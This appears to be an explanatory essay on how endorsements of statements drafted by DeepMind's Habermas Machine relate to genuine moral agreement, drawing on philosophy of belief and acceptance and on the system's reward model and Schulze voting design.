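# Endorsement of AI-drafted group statements and genuine moral agreement

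## What does a person do when endorsing a group statement written by an AI?

A group statement is a short text offered as a group's shared view on one question. Juries, committees and negotiators have long had to agree on such texts, and researchers have now trained AI systems to write them. The best known is the Habermas Machine, built by Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. People who disagreed about a public question read a statement the machine had written for their group, and they often reported agreeing with it. It is less clear what they were doing when they reported agreement.

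The machine runs on a large language model, a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Further training can adapt such a program to a particular job. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the system, explains that the designers trained one copy of the model to draft group statements and another to predict how much each member of the group would agree with each draft.

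Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh reasons on a shared question, usually before someone decides it. One formal version is the citizens' assembly, a small, representative group of randomly selected citizens. France, Canada and Iceland have used large assemblies to make national policy decisions. A mediator is a third party who helps people in a dispute find terms they can all accept. The Habermas Machine imitates a "caucus mediator", who meets each person privately and then makes a proposal to everyone. It is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

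Some critics deny that the procedure is deliberation, since the participants never talk to one another. In *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post for the computing magazine CACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that finding consensus by machine, without human interaction, cannot reasonably be called deliberation. *Towards Automating Deliberation*, a critique of the machine's design, objects that the machine limits participation to an individual and private space. Tessler has conceded part of the point, calling the approach "minimally deliberative", according to *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), The GovLab's report on a public talk.

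This dispute affects how to interpret an endorsement. People who argue face to face reveal a lot about why they agree through what they concede and what they keep asking. Any judgement about what a participant in the DeepMind study came to think has to rest on a written opinion, a written critique, some ratings and rankings, and a few survey answers.

### A discussion of compulsory voting

The supplementary materials to the 2024 study include a discussion of compulsory voting among five people. Working alone, each participant first had five minutes to write a paragraph of 10 to 200 words giving their own view, and most added a justification. The system then turned the five paragraphs into four candidate statements, which the participants ranked. A voting rule combined their rankings to pick a winner.

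To compare designs, the researchers changed the usual arrangement for this session and took the four candidate statements from four versions of the system, the full machine and three with parts removed. The full machine's statement won the first vote. It said that compulsory voting might have benefits but was mainly against it. It also included a compromise that none of the five participants had suggested, which was that the government should invest in raising turnout without coercion.

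The participants could then criticise the winning text, again in private, and the system used their criticisms to produce a new set of candidates. The new texts changed only minor details of the earlier winner. This time the group chose a text from one of the reduced versions. Participant 1 had stopped taking part by then, for unclear reasons.

At the end of the study, four of the five participants had converged in their own positions on the view that the government should not fine people for failing to vote. Participant 1 still dissented.

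The four-to-one count concerns fines, though a newspaper might report it as the group reaching agreement. The statement covered more than fines. It conceded something to the supporters of compulsion, rejected compulsion, and proposed a plan for turnout. A participant could have voted for it because of any one of these and cared little about the rest.

The turnout plan is the hardest part to interpret. Nobody had mentioned it beforehand, so people who voted for the text could not simply have been confirming an opinion they had already written down. One voter may have thought the plan was right when they first read it, and another may have thought it harmless.

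### Rating a statement and rating a position

Tessler and colleagues asked participants about each group statement, "do you personally agree with this statement?", and offered seven answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Agreeing in this way, or voting for the statement, is an endorsement, whatever the person's state of mind. Participants also rated the quality of each statement's argument, regardless of their own opinion. They knew that an algorithm had written the statements.

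Endorsing a group statement is a small act. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked in a forerunner of the Habermas Machine. Each participant saw the question on a screen, with their own written opinion as a reminder and the candidate statement underneath. They used two drop-down menus to rate their agreement with the statement and its quality, and had about a minute for each statement.

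Participants rated every text twice so that the researchers could check whether their two ratings roughly matched. In the evaluation sessions, about three in ten participants were not consistent enough, and the researchers discarded their ratings. For at least those participants, a single rating is poor evidence of a settled judgement.

The other kind of question was about a position statement, which restates the question under discussion as a claim. For "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" the claim was "We should lower the speed limit on roads." The wording is fixed in advance, so no machine adjusts it to please the group. Bakker and colleagues asked for this position rating once, before participants rated any candidate text, to find out how divided each group was. Tessler and colleagues asked for it twice in each session, before the first of the three discussions and after the last.

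A group statement does not exist until the discussion is under way, so nobody can rate it beforehand, and a high rating at the end cannot be compared with an earlier one. People can rate a position both before and after the discussion, and a change in that rating is at least some evidence that their view has moved.

A discussion from the 2022 study shows how much endorsing a statement can differ from moral agreement. Four people considered whether to ban smoking in the home. One of the texts they rated said that smoking should be banned in public places but not in the home, because the home is private. Another said that it should be banned in the home if children are present.

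| Participant | Own written opinion | Rating of the text against a home ban | Rating of the text for a ban where children are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Against a ban, as impossible to police | Somewhat agree | Neutral |
| 2 | Against a ban, as none of the government's business | Strongly agree | Agree |
| 3 | For a ban, to relieve the health service | Somewhat disagree | Disagree |
| 4 | Against a ban, but would ban smoking around children | Strongly agree | Neutral |

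Participants 2 and 4 both strongly agreed with the first text, the highest rating. It matched participant 2's opinion on almost every point but left out the exception participant 4 had made for children. The other text included that exception, yet participant 4 was neutral about that text. Participant 2 agreed with it, despite having written that the government had no place imposing a ban in the home. Participant 1 had objected mainly on practical grounds but somewhat agreed with a text based on privacy.

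The mention of children may have reminded participant 2 of a case that the original opinion had overlooked, or the text may merely have seemed reasonable, or the participant may have clicked in haste. A single group cannot show how common any of this is, but it does show that people can rate a text highly when it omits something they said or gives a reason other than their own.

Bakker and colleagues also needed one figure for a whole group's response to a statement. They counted the members who at least somewhat agreed and divided by the number who took either side, leaving out neutral answers:

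$$\frac{n_{\text{agree}}}{n_{\text{agree}} + n_{\text{disagree}}}$$

For the text against a home ban this gives 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. In an appendix they remark that "consent" may be a better term for what the figure measures. That seems right, since people can consent to a text without changing their values. The term is also more modest than the description in the paper's abstract of helping groups "align their values with one another".

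### Persuaded, or content to let the text stand

Imagine two members of a group like the one that discussed compulsory voting. Both began in favour of fines, and both answer "agree" when they see the final statement. The first has changed her mind. She now thinks it wrong to punish people for staying at home on election day, and she would say so to a friend the following week. The second still thinks that fines would be right. He finds the text fair to both sides, sees little to gain by holding out, and is content to let it stand. The two endorsements are identical in the data. (A third member might have opposed fines all along and simply liked the way the machine put it.)

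Tessler and colleagues, who designed the system, write that users may endorse a statement because they believe it represents the outcome of a fair process, a kind of "settled disagreement", rather than because it fits their own view entirely. In CACM, Sætra asks whether the machine only helps people to "find a linguistic compromise" while the underlying tensions remain. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several critiques of the system and finds a recurring complaint that endorsement alone is not enough to judge the quality of a deliberation.

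Position ratings can help distinguish the two members. If both answer candidly, her rating should change and his should not. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* relies on this kind of evidence to infer that some beliefs changed in the 2024 study. But a position rating covers only the fixed claim. It would not show what either member thought of the turnout plan, or what their reasons were.

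The difference matters most when somebody claims that a group has reached moral agreement. Genuine moral agreement means that several people believe the same moral claim and understand it in the same way, so there is some reason to expect them to judge the next case alike. If they have only chosen not to object to a text, anyone who reports moral agreement is attributing to them a conviction they may not have. Bakker and colleagues warn of a related misuse, in which someone presents a consensus statement as unanimous and uses it to justify actions that would otherwise be unwarranted.

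Many of the questions in these studies are policy questions with a moral part, which adds a further complication. Bakker and colleagues started from 152 handwritten questions, most in the form "Should we...?" or "Should the government...?", including whether to subsidise home insulation, ban short-haul flights within the UK, or adopt blasphemy laws. A language model generated thousands more on the same pattern. The researchers then removed any that seemed likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views, which probably also removed some of the sharper moral disputes.

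Compulsory voting is typical of the questions that remained. It raises factual questions, such as whether fines raise turnout and what it costs to collect them. It also raises the moral questions of whether citizens owe one another a vote and whether the state may punish people who don't vote. Someone who firmly believes in a duty to vote may oppose fines because they think fines don't work, while someone who sees no such duty may oppose them as unjust. Both would reject the claim that the government should fine non-voters, before and after the discussion. Both could also sincerely endorse a statement that recommends other ways of raising turnout, while still disagreeing about whether anyone has a duty to vote.

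## What kinds of agreement can lie behind the same rating?

Philosophers and linguists described several ways of agreeing without sharing a belief decades before AI drafted group statements. Some of their distinctions concern one person's state of mind, and others concern what must hold between people for "we agree" to be true. Both kinds matter for interpreting a participant's answer of "agree" to a text about compulsory voting.

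### Believing a claim and accepting it

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished two attitudes toward a claim in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, to believe a claim is to be disposed to feel that it is true when one thinks about the subject. To accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think, whether or not one feels that it is true. People can choose what they accept but not what they believe. Cohen asked whether a jury's verdict should declare belief or acceptance. A juror who has read about the case in a newspaper may feel sure that the defendant is guilty and still refuse to treat guilt as established, because the evidence in court fell short.

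Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, adopts the distinction but thinks that belief involves more than a feeling. People who believe a claim tend to say yes when asked about it, to feel that it is so, and to believe whatever they think follows from it. They also tend to reason from it, to act on it, and to be surprised if it turns out to be false. People who accept the claim without believing it have nearly all the same tendencies, though perhaps with more hesitation. They mainly lack the feeling that the claim is so.

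One of Alston's examples is a philosopher who has weighed the arguments about free will and chosen a side but still has doubts. She states the view as her position, defends it against objections and draws conclusions from it, so she looks like a believer. This makes it hard for researchers to infer belief from ratings, because a person who accepts a claim without believing it also tends to say yes to it. Asking similar questions in the same setting may only produce similar answers.

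Changing the setting is more promising. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context but not in another where it is also relevant. He distinguishes accepting a claim from merely supposing or pretending that it is true. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, gives the example of a lawyer who thinks, on the evidence, that her client is guilty. She may accept his innocence in the courtroom but not at brunch with friends. Beliefs don't normally vary like this. Soter remarks that it would be very odd to believe on Tuesdays but not on Thursdays that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun.

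Some philosophers think people store their beliefs in fragments and draw on different ones in different situations. If so, a view that someone expresses in an experiment but not in the pub could still be a belief. As Soter reads them, though, these philosophers do not think people choose which fragment to use, whereas the lawyer chooses what to take for granted in court.

An online deliberation is a context with its own purpose. Participants are asked to help find a text the group can share, and they have an hour to do it while accommodating strangers' opinions. One of them might treat "turnout is worth raising" as settled for that hour because the group needs a starting point, and then never think about it again.

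### The common ground of a conversation

The DeepMind researchers describe their machine as helping people find "common ground", an expression that also has a technical meaning in the study of language. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, uses it for the background information that people in a conversation take for granted and expect one another to take for granted. In the simplest conversations, this is whatever they commonly believe. A claim is common belief if everyone in the group believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. Writing $E$ for "everyone in the group believes that", the definition is:

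$$\text{common belief in } \varphi: \quad E\varphi \;\land\; EE\varphi \;\land\; EEE\varphi \;\land\; \dots$$

The second condition is already demanding. Five people may each believe that it is wrong to fine non-voters, but if one of them suspects that the others are only being polite, the group has no common belief about it.

In many conversations, people accept things without believing them. They may assume something for a while, or keep up a pretence that they all recognise as one. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice sees Bob holding his baby daughter and asks, "how old is he?" Bob may prefer to answer the question without correcting her. If he does, he accepts as part of the common ground that the baby is a boy, even though he doesn't believe it, so that the conversation can continue.

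Stalnaker's definition of common ground, which *What is common ground?* quotes, therefore begins with acceptance. All the members accept the claim, all believe that all accept it, and so on. With $A$ for "everyone in the group accepts that", this becomes:

$$\text{common ground: } \quad A\varphi \;\land\; EA\varphi \;\land\; EEA\varphi \;\land\; \dots$$

The machine's designers have adopted a version of this idea. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* defines common ground as the claims that people accept in order to have a conversation, which need not be among their "deep personal beliefs". It may be a declaration of shared values ("We believe...") or a text that records where the group agrees and differs, as an agenda for later discussion. Tessler and colleagues were less explicit in 2024, but they also wrote that a group builds common ground by mutually accepting a pool of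 information, which can then inform later proposals. Their remark about "settled disagreement" suggests a similar view.

By this standard, someone who still favours fines for non-voters but is content to let the group's statement stand counts as a success, because he has found common ground with the others. But he was asked whether he personally agreed with the statement, and if he were candid he might well say no. The designers say they aim for acceptance, but the wording of their main question fits belief better. A high rating could therefore overstate how many people share a conviction. It could also understate how many would accept the text as a starting point, since some of those people will have answered the question literally.

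The ratings also don't test the later conditions in Stalnaker's definition. At best, they support the first condition, that everyone accepted the text. Participants worked in private. They learned which statement had won and could guess that the others found it tolerable, but Tessler and colleagues describe no step in which participants learned how strongly the others had endorsed it.

### Can a group believe something that its members do not?

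When a text says "we believe", most readers probably assume that the people concerned believe it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* calls this the "simple summative account", on which a group believes a claim if and only if all or most of its members do.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert rejected that account in *Modelling collective belief* (1987), arguing that a group's belief depends on "joint acceptance" by its members. Townsend (2015), in *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief*, quotes an example from her later work. Roz thinks that no country is ever justified in taking up arms against another. Mark forcefully declares that a defensive war is justifiable. Roz doesn't want an argument, so she says, "Yes, indeed." According to Gilbert, either of them can now properly say "We believe that a defensive war is justifiable", and this would be true even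 if Mark didn't believe it either.

Gilbert explains this as the result of a joint commitment. Each person has shown the other that they are ready to let the claim stand as their shared view, much as two people might commit to going for a walk together. Each then owes it to the other to speak and act in line with it. Roz doesn't have to pretend she has changed her mind, but if she wants to disagree, she should first say something like "personally, I don't believe that". If she flatly contradicts the shared view, Mark has grounds to complain.

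The main objection is that this isn't belief. Wray (2001), in *Collective belief and acceptance*, argues that it is a kind of acceptance, because groups adopt such views as a means to their goals. If we treat it as belief, groups will seem to change their minds for irrelevant reasons. Townsend gives two grounds for the objection. The first is that belief aims at truth, while Roz agreed only to avoid an argument. The second is that people cannot believe things at will, and Roz decided to agree.

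Gilbert replies that her critics should look at the group rather than its members. Roz's wish for a quiet life helps cause the shared view, but it is not the group's reason for holding it. In *Belief and acceptance as features of groups*, Gilbert adds that the name "collective acceptance" better fits something else.

Townsend thinks Gilbert's account still needs repair, and gives the example of a tobacco company. Its members might commit themselves to believing, as a company, that smoking does not cause cancer, because the belief would be good for business. They would have considered whether the belief was useful but not whether it was true, and it would be strange to say that the company believed it. Townsend proposes that a group believes a claim only when its members are jointly committed to the claim as true, which means they have settled whether it is true. Three allied governments might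 do this by discussing whether their bombing campaign will achieve its goal and concluding that it won't, even if each had its own motives for wanting the bombing to stop. Roz and Mark settle nothing about defensive war, so on Townsend's version of the account they have no collective belief.

Shokri's account depends more directly on what the members think. It requires a sufficient majority to believe that the claim holds given certain considerations tied to the group, and to believe that the majority believes this. A committee member could hold the first belief by thinking "given what this committee is for, we should recommend a ban", without favouring a ban in any other role.

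None of these accounts implies that Roz herself believes defensive war is justifiable. If Gilbert is right, someone can properly say "we believe" on behalf of people who individually think otherwise, so the phrase is poor evidence of what any of them thinks. Her critics' view implies that the phrase is misleading in such cases.

The DeepMind groups probably didn't form joint commitments in Gilbert's sense either. Roz said yes to Mark in person, whereas the participants each answered a question about their personal agreement in private and had no chance to assure one another of anything. If one of them contradicted the group's statement a week later, the others would be unlikely to feel entitled to rebuke them.

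John Beatty and Alfred Moore adapted Gilbert's idea to scientific panels in "Should We Aim for Consensus?" (2010). They argue that demanding unanimity harms scientific deliberation and makes it less transparent. They recommend "deliberative acceptance", in which the members let a conclusion stand as the group's position after good deliberation and openly report that a minority still disagrees. A persistent minority that the others cannot dismiss counts in the conclusion's favour, because the conclusion has had to survive serious criticism.

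Some endorsements of AI-drafted statements may be like this. But a panel member has heard the arguments and can judge how well the others answered them, while a participant who knows the others' views only through the machine's drafts has much less basis for that judgment.

### Agreeing on a conclusion for different reasons

People who sincerely agree on a conclusion may still have different reasons for it, and philosophers disagree about how much this matters. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas distinguishes a consensus, which rests on reasons that convince everyone in the same way, from a compromise, which each party can accept for its own reasons. On this view, some of the agreements reached through the Habermas Machine would be compromises. In the 2022 discussion of smoking, for example, a participant who thought a ban on smoking at home would be impossible to police somewhat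 agreed with a statement that rejected the ban for privacy reasons. The participant may also have found the privacy argument convincing, or may have cared only about the conclusion.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls described an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religious and philosophical outlooks endorse the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons drawn from their own outlook. He contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that the parties keep only while it suits them. His example was religious toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Each side held that rulers should uphold the true faith, and would have stopped tolerating the other once it was strong enough to do so.

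Rawls distinguishes the two by asking whether people would keep to the agreement if the balance of power shifted in their favour. Researchers cannot apply this test in a one-hour study among strangers, because no participant gains or loses power.

Genuine moral agreement requires people to share a moral belief, but not their reasons for it, so an overlapping consensus can qualify but a truce does not. The reasons still affect how far the agreement extends. Two people might both oppose fining non-voters, one only because fines don't work and the other because she thinks they are unjust. If somebody devises a fine that raises turnout, the first may change sides, but the second has no reason to.

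In "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that people often agree on what to do without settling the theory behind it. They may agree to protect endangered species, some because they care about nature for its own sake and others because they hope for new medicines. Sunstein also describes cases where people agree on a principle but not on what follows from it, as when they agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion.

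A group statement could get higher ratings by omitting contested reasons or by staying general enough for readers to supply their own details, since both give readers less to reject. The second is more likely to mislead readers, because they may not notice that they disagree with each other.

John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer used the term "meta-consensus" in "Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals" (2006) for agreement about the terms of a dispute. Opponents may recognise one another's values as legitimate, find one another's factual beliefs credible, or agree on which options are worth considering. They can do all three and still want different outcomes.

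*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, citing work by André Bächtiger and colleagues, uses the same word in another sense, to describe participants who accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, without fully agreeing with its content. Either kind of agreement can occur without the other. Someone might think a vote was fair but find the other side's values contemptible, while someone else might respect the opposing values but think the organisers rigged the vote. Only the first person has a reason to approve a text they disagree with.

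The sociologist Philippe Urfalino has studied assemblies that decide without voting. A speaker proposes a conclusion, and if nobody objects, it becomes the decision. Urfalino calls this "apparent consensus". Some of those who stay silent are convinced, while others have reservations that they don't think are worth pressing. The DeepMind procedure requires everyone to choose a rating, but a participant can choose "somewhat agree" while holding similar reservations.

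### Six states behind one sentence

For interpreting a rating, these distinctions reduce to six states. For each state, the last column of the table gives a consequence that would distinguish it from the other five in a clear case.

| State | Definition | Distinctive consequence |
|---|---|---|
| New shared belief | People come to believe the same claim, understood in the same way, when at least some of them did not believe it before. | Their answers about the claim and about related cases change together, and the change lasts in other settings. |
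| Better articulation | A person prefers the group's text because it expresses a belief they already held more clearly than their own words did. | Their answers about particular cases already fitted the text before they saw it. |
| Acceptance | A person chooses to treat the claim as given for some purpose, with or without believing it. | They reason from the claim when serving that purpose and may set it aside elsewhere. |
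| Ratification | A person approves the text because the process seems fair, not because they believe its content. | They withdraw their approval on learning that the process was unfair, although the text is unchanged. |
| Acquiescence | A person goes along with the text out of habit, politeness, fatigue or pressure, without judging its content. | They agree just as readily with a text that says the opposite, without knowing where either came from. |
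| Same words understood differently | People each believe the text but take it to make different claims. | They reach opposite verdicts on the same case, and each cites the text in support. |

Everyone described below answered "agree" to this invented group statement on assisted dying: "Doctors should be allowed to help a dying person end their life, provided that strong safeguards protect the vulnerable."

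Helen was against assisted dying when the session began. She feared that families would pressure elderly relatives, and the discussion has persuaded her that the law can prevent this. Her position rating rises, and so does her support for things the statement doesn't mention, such as letting hospices offer assisted dying on their premises. If the others in her group now believe the same claim, or already did, they have a new shared belief. They needn't share her reasons, since some may care most about relieving pain and others about personal choice, and they might still disagree about a dying patient who is in no pain.

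Omar has supported assisted dying for years. His own paragraph was muddled, and the statement says in one sentence what he was trying to say. His position rating doesn't change because he already held that view. The survey answers that Tessler and colleagues collected allow for many such cases. In 66.6% of rounds, participants chose the final group opinion over their own original text as the best expression of their current view, but they reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in only 30.1%. In more than a third of rounds, participants therefore preferred the group's text without reporting any movement towards it. We can't assume that the group's text articulated their view better in all of those rounds, because a polite or tired participant could have given the same answers.

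Ruth believes that it is always wrong to end a life deliberately. But she expects Parliament to change the law whatever she thinks, and she wants the group to spend its time on the safeguards. For that purpose, she accepts that doctors may help. In the discussion she argues for waiting periods and independent checks, and a listener would take her for a cautious supporter, but at church on Sunday she speaks against any change in the law.

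Daniel has no settled view on assisted dying. He endorses the statement because he thinks everyone in the group had an equal say, and he would have endorsed a statement against assisted dying if the same process had produced it. He would withdraw his endorsement if he learned that a fault in the system had deleted two of the five opinions. Omar would still endorse the statement after learning this, since it would still match what he believes.

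Priya has been reading statements for fifty minutes and clicks "agree" to finish. If the next statement said that doctors should never help a patient to die, she would click "agree" again. Daniel might also have approved a statement against assisted dying, but only if he knew that a fair process had produced it.

Tom and Grace both sincerely believe the statement. To Tom, a "dying person" is someone with less than six months to live. Grace includes anyone with an incurable illness that will eventually kill them. Somebody then asks them about a woman with motor neurone disease who may live for another three years. Tom says doctors may not help her, because she is not yet dying, while Grace says they may. Each can quote the statement in support, and neither had reason to suspect they disagreed until the question came up.

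People can also endorse words without attaching a definite meaning to them. *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True*, by the philosopher Pascal Engel, separates belief and acceptance from "holding true", which a person can do without understanding what they believe. A participant might hold it true that "strong safeguards" should protect the vulnerable without having any idea what such a safeguard would be. Their understanding of the statement would then give them no basis for saying whether two doctors' signatures would be enough.

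Real participants will often be in more than one of these states. Omar may also think that the process was fair. News of a fault would then leave his rating unchanged, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that fairness had never mattered to him. Helen's new belief may match Tom's interpretation of "dying" or Grace's, so her position rating could change without her agreeing with both of them. Ruth's case is harder still, because the evidence that distinguishes her from a believer is what she says at church, which an online study does not record.

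## How does the Habermas Machine choose the statement it shows?

The Habermas Machine writes many drafts of a group statement, predicts how each member would rank them, and uses those rankings to simulate an election among the drafts. Members vote only on the winners of these elections, so they never see most of the drafts.

### Drafts, scores and a simulated election

Tessler and colleagues built the machine from two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. The larger version, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), drafts the statements. The researchers trained it further on statements that earlier participants had rated as high quality, taken from 578 groups discussing 1,630 questions. Given a question and a group's written opinions, the model produces 16 candidate statements.

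The smaller version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is the personalised reward model. It takes the question, one member's opinion and one candidate statement, and returns a score for how much that member is likely to agree with the statement. Five members and 16 candidates give a table of 80 scores. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, call this kind of table a "will matrix". The Habermas Machine uses a model to infer the entries, whereas on Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's short statements, the entries are the participants' own votes.

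The reward model learned from rankings. Earlier participants had put several statements in order of how far they agreed with them, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of four statements gives six pairs. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into scores. If $r_i(a)$ is the score of statement $a$ for a person with opinion $i$, the probability that this person prefers $a$ to $b$ is:

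$$P_i(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r_i(a)}}{e^{r_i(a)} + e^{r_i(b)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

This formula uses only the difference between two scores. If two people rank four statements in the same order, they supply the same six comparisons, even if one likes all four statements and the other dislikes them all. The rankings therefore show which statements a person agrees with more, but not whether the person agrees with any of them.

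Tessler and colleagues also trained the reward model on an auxiliary task, predicting whether people had rated a statement's quality as high or low. This may help it give badly argued statements lower scores. But the two objectives may overlap. Bakker and colleagues warned after their 2022 study that people might use "quality" as a proxy for agreement.

The machine converts each member's 16 scores into a predicted ranking, and a voting rule combines these rankings to pick a winner. The machine repeats this procedure for each statement it offers the group, so offering four takes 64 drafts. Participants then rank these statements, and the same voting rule picks the group's winner from their real rankings.

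The critiques start a second round, in which the drafting model receives them and the first winner along with the original opinions. The reward model uses each member's critique as well as their opinion. After another vote, the participants choose between the first winner and the revised statement.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that, in comparisons with the reduced versions of the machine, the simulated election contributed most to groups' high endorsement of the statements. Choosing well among drafts apparently mattered more than training the model to write them.

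### How a qualified text wins

The voting rule is the Schulze method. It compares the candidate statements two at a time and counts how many voters prefer each. A candidate that beats every other candidate wins.

Sometimes no candidate does, because the results form a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then looks at chains of victories leading from one candidate to another. A chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. If $d(x,y)$ is the number of voters who prefer $x$ to $y$, the strongest chain from $a$ to $b$ has strength:

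$$p(a,b) = \max_{\text{chains from } a \text{ to } b} \;\; \min_{\text{links } x \to y} \; d(x,y)$$

Candidate $a$ wins if $p(a,b)$ is at least as large as $p(b,a)$ for every rival $b$.

An invented group of five shows how this works when there is no circle. They are choosing among three texts about compulsory voting:

- **For:** "The government should fine people who do not vote."
- **Against:** "The government should never fine people for not voting."
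- **Qualified:** "Voting is a civic duty, but the government should fine non-voters only if other ways of raising turnout have failed."

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and Beth | For | Qualified | Against |
| Carl and Dora | Against | Qualified | For |
| Elin | Qualified | Against | For |

| Contest | Result | Who prefers the winner |
|---|---|---|
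| Qualified against For | 3–2 | Carl, Dora, Elin |
| Qualified against Against | 3–2 | Amir, Beth, Elin |
| Against against For | 3–2 | Carl, Dora, Elin |

The qualified text wins both its contests, even though only one of the five members ranked it first. It would have come last if the group had counted only first choices.

The qualified text can win even if no one ranks it first, but in a group of five this requires a fourth candidate. Suppose the machine also drafts a text calling for a referendum on fines. Elin ranks it first and the qualified text second, while the other four rank it third. The qualified text beats the referendum text 4–1 and still beats the other two 3–2. This could not happen with only the original three texts, because if no one ranked the qualified text first, at least three of the five people would rank the same firm text first, and that text would beat it.

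Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method partly because it keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote. A model that writes 16 drafts from the same opinions may well produce several that differ by only a few words. If only first choices counted, supporters of the statement in favour of fines could split their votes among five versions of it, and a less popular statement could win. Under the Schulze method, adding copies of a statement neither helps nor harms it.

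Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, point out that this protection is brittle because it applies only when every voter treats the copies alike in relation to the other candidates, and real drafts may fall just short of that. They also think the protection can work against common ground. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, all 99 count for no more than one, so the insulting statement wins if a slight majority prefers it.

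They also object more broadly that the Schulze method favours majorities. Suppose Elin now ranks the texts as Amir and Beth do. The text for fines then beats each of the other two texts 3–2, no matter how strongly Carl and Dora object to it.

Chooi and colleagues would give minorities a veto in proportion to their size. Members who make up a share $s$ of the group could block a text if they all prefer more than a share $1 - s$ of all the texts to it. Carl and Dora are 40% of the group, so their threshold is 60%. They both prefer two of the three texts, or 67%, to the text for fines, so they can block it. Amir, Beth and Elin can block the text against fines in the same way. That leaves only the qualified text, which this time is nobody's first choice.

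In the 2024 experiments, minorities influenced the statements. Tessler and colleagues estimated how much by converting the texts into numerical vectors and comparing them. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, which suggests that the critiques helped them. Chooi and colleagues reply that these are averages, and that claiming to have found common ground requires a guarantee that holds in every group.

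### Adding up scores instead of counting votes

The machine's 2022 forerunner had no simulated election. Bakker and colleagues also had a 70-billion-parameter model write 16 candidates and a reward model score them for each person, but they combined the scores with a social welfare function. This is a formula from economics that turns individual benefits into one figure for a group. They used a family of such functions, where $u_i$ is person $i$'s predicted agreement:

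$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{\,1-\alpha} + u_2^{\,1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{\,1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much inequality counts against a text. At zero, the function gives the ordinary average, which is the utilitarian choice. As $\alpha$ grows, low scores matter more, until only the least satisfied member counts. The researchers call that extreme Rawlsian, because John Rawls argued for judging arrangements by how the worst-off fare. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean.)

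In the group where Elin has joined the supporters of fines, suppose each member's predicted agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, is 7 for their favourite text, 5 for the qualified text and 1 for their least favourite. The averages are then 4.6 for the text for fines, 5 for the qualified text and 3.4 for the text against. The lowest individual scores, in the same order, are 1, 5 and 1. The utilitarian and Rawlsian functions would both choose the qualified text, but the Schulze method would choose the text for fines.

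In their main experiments, Bakker and colleagues used the utilitarian function. When they compared it with more egalitarian ones, they found no reliable difference in average agreement or in the agreement of the most dissenting member. They suggest that the statements with the highest predicted average agreement already reflected minority views.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* explains that adding up scores assumes one person's strength of feeling can be weighed directly against another's, and may reward participants who exaggerate. Rankings avoid both problems but don't record how strongly people feel. Carl's ranking is the same whether he mildly prefers the qualified text to fines or thinks fines are an outrage.

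Any selection rule can only choose among the available drafts. The same essay reports that the 2024 system had no special mechanism for making the drafts diverse, beyond preventing exact repeats. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that a fair vote at the end cannot reveal biases in how the model wrote the drafts. Their program instead builds a statement one word or part of a word at a time, searching for the text that best suits the least satisfied member. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system that keeps the Schulze vote but gives each user an AI agent, which can add its own draft if it judges that an important position is missing.

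### Does the design favour vague wording?

All these methods are meant to produce a text that suits the members' opinions. The Habermas Machine's reward model was trained on rankings and quality ratings of statements, but not on the position ratings, which could show that somebody's view had changed. Helen, whom the discussion persuaded to support assisted dying, might rank the group's statement first. So might Omar, who had supported it for years, and Ruth, who still thinks it wrong but wants to improve the safeguards. The reward model would treat all three rankings alike.

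The design does not penalise persuasion. If some kinds of text tend to change readers' minds, readers may rank them highly, and the machine will then select more texts like them. But a text can rank just as highly if people merely tolerate it more than the alternatives.

This may give vague wording an advantage. The statement on assisted dying might have lost Grace's support if it had limited "dying person" to someone with six months to live, and Tom's if it had included every incurable illness. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), who worked with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describe the same danger in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*. They write that people with different views agree more easily on "anodyne or abstract statements", so methods that select only for agreement may favour them. Such statements may be of little use as the basis for a peace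 agreement.

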